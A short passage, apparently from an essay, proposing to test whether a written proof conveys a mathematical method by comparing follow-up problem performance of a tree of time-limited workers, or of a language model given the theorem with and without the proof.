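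A tree of workers with fifteen minutes each could attempt the same follow-up problems, with a pointer to the rewritten paper. If the tree solved as many as the students who had talked to a specialist, it would have used the method successfully, even if no single worker could explain it. The test would be even easier to run with a language model trained before the results appeared. One copy would get only the theorem and another would also get the proof, so any difference in the number of follow-up problems they solved would come from the written argument.
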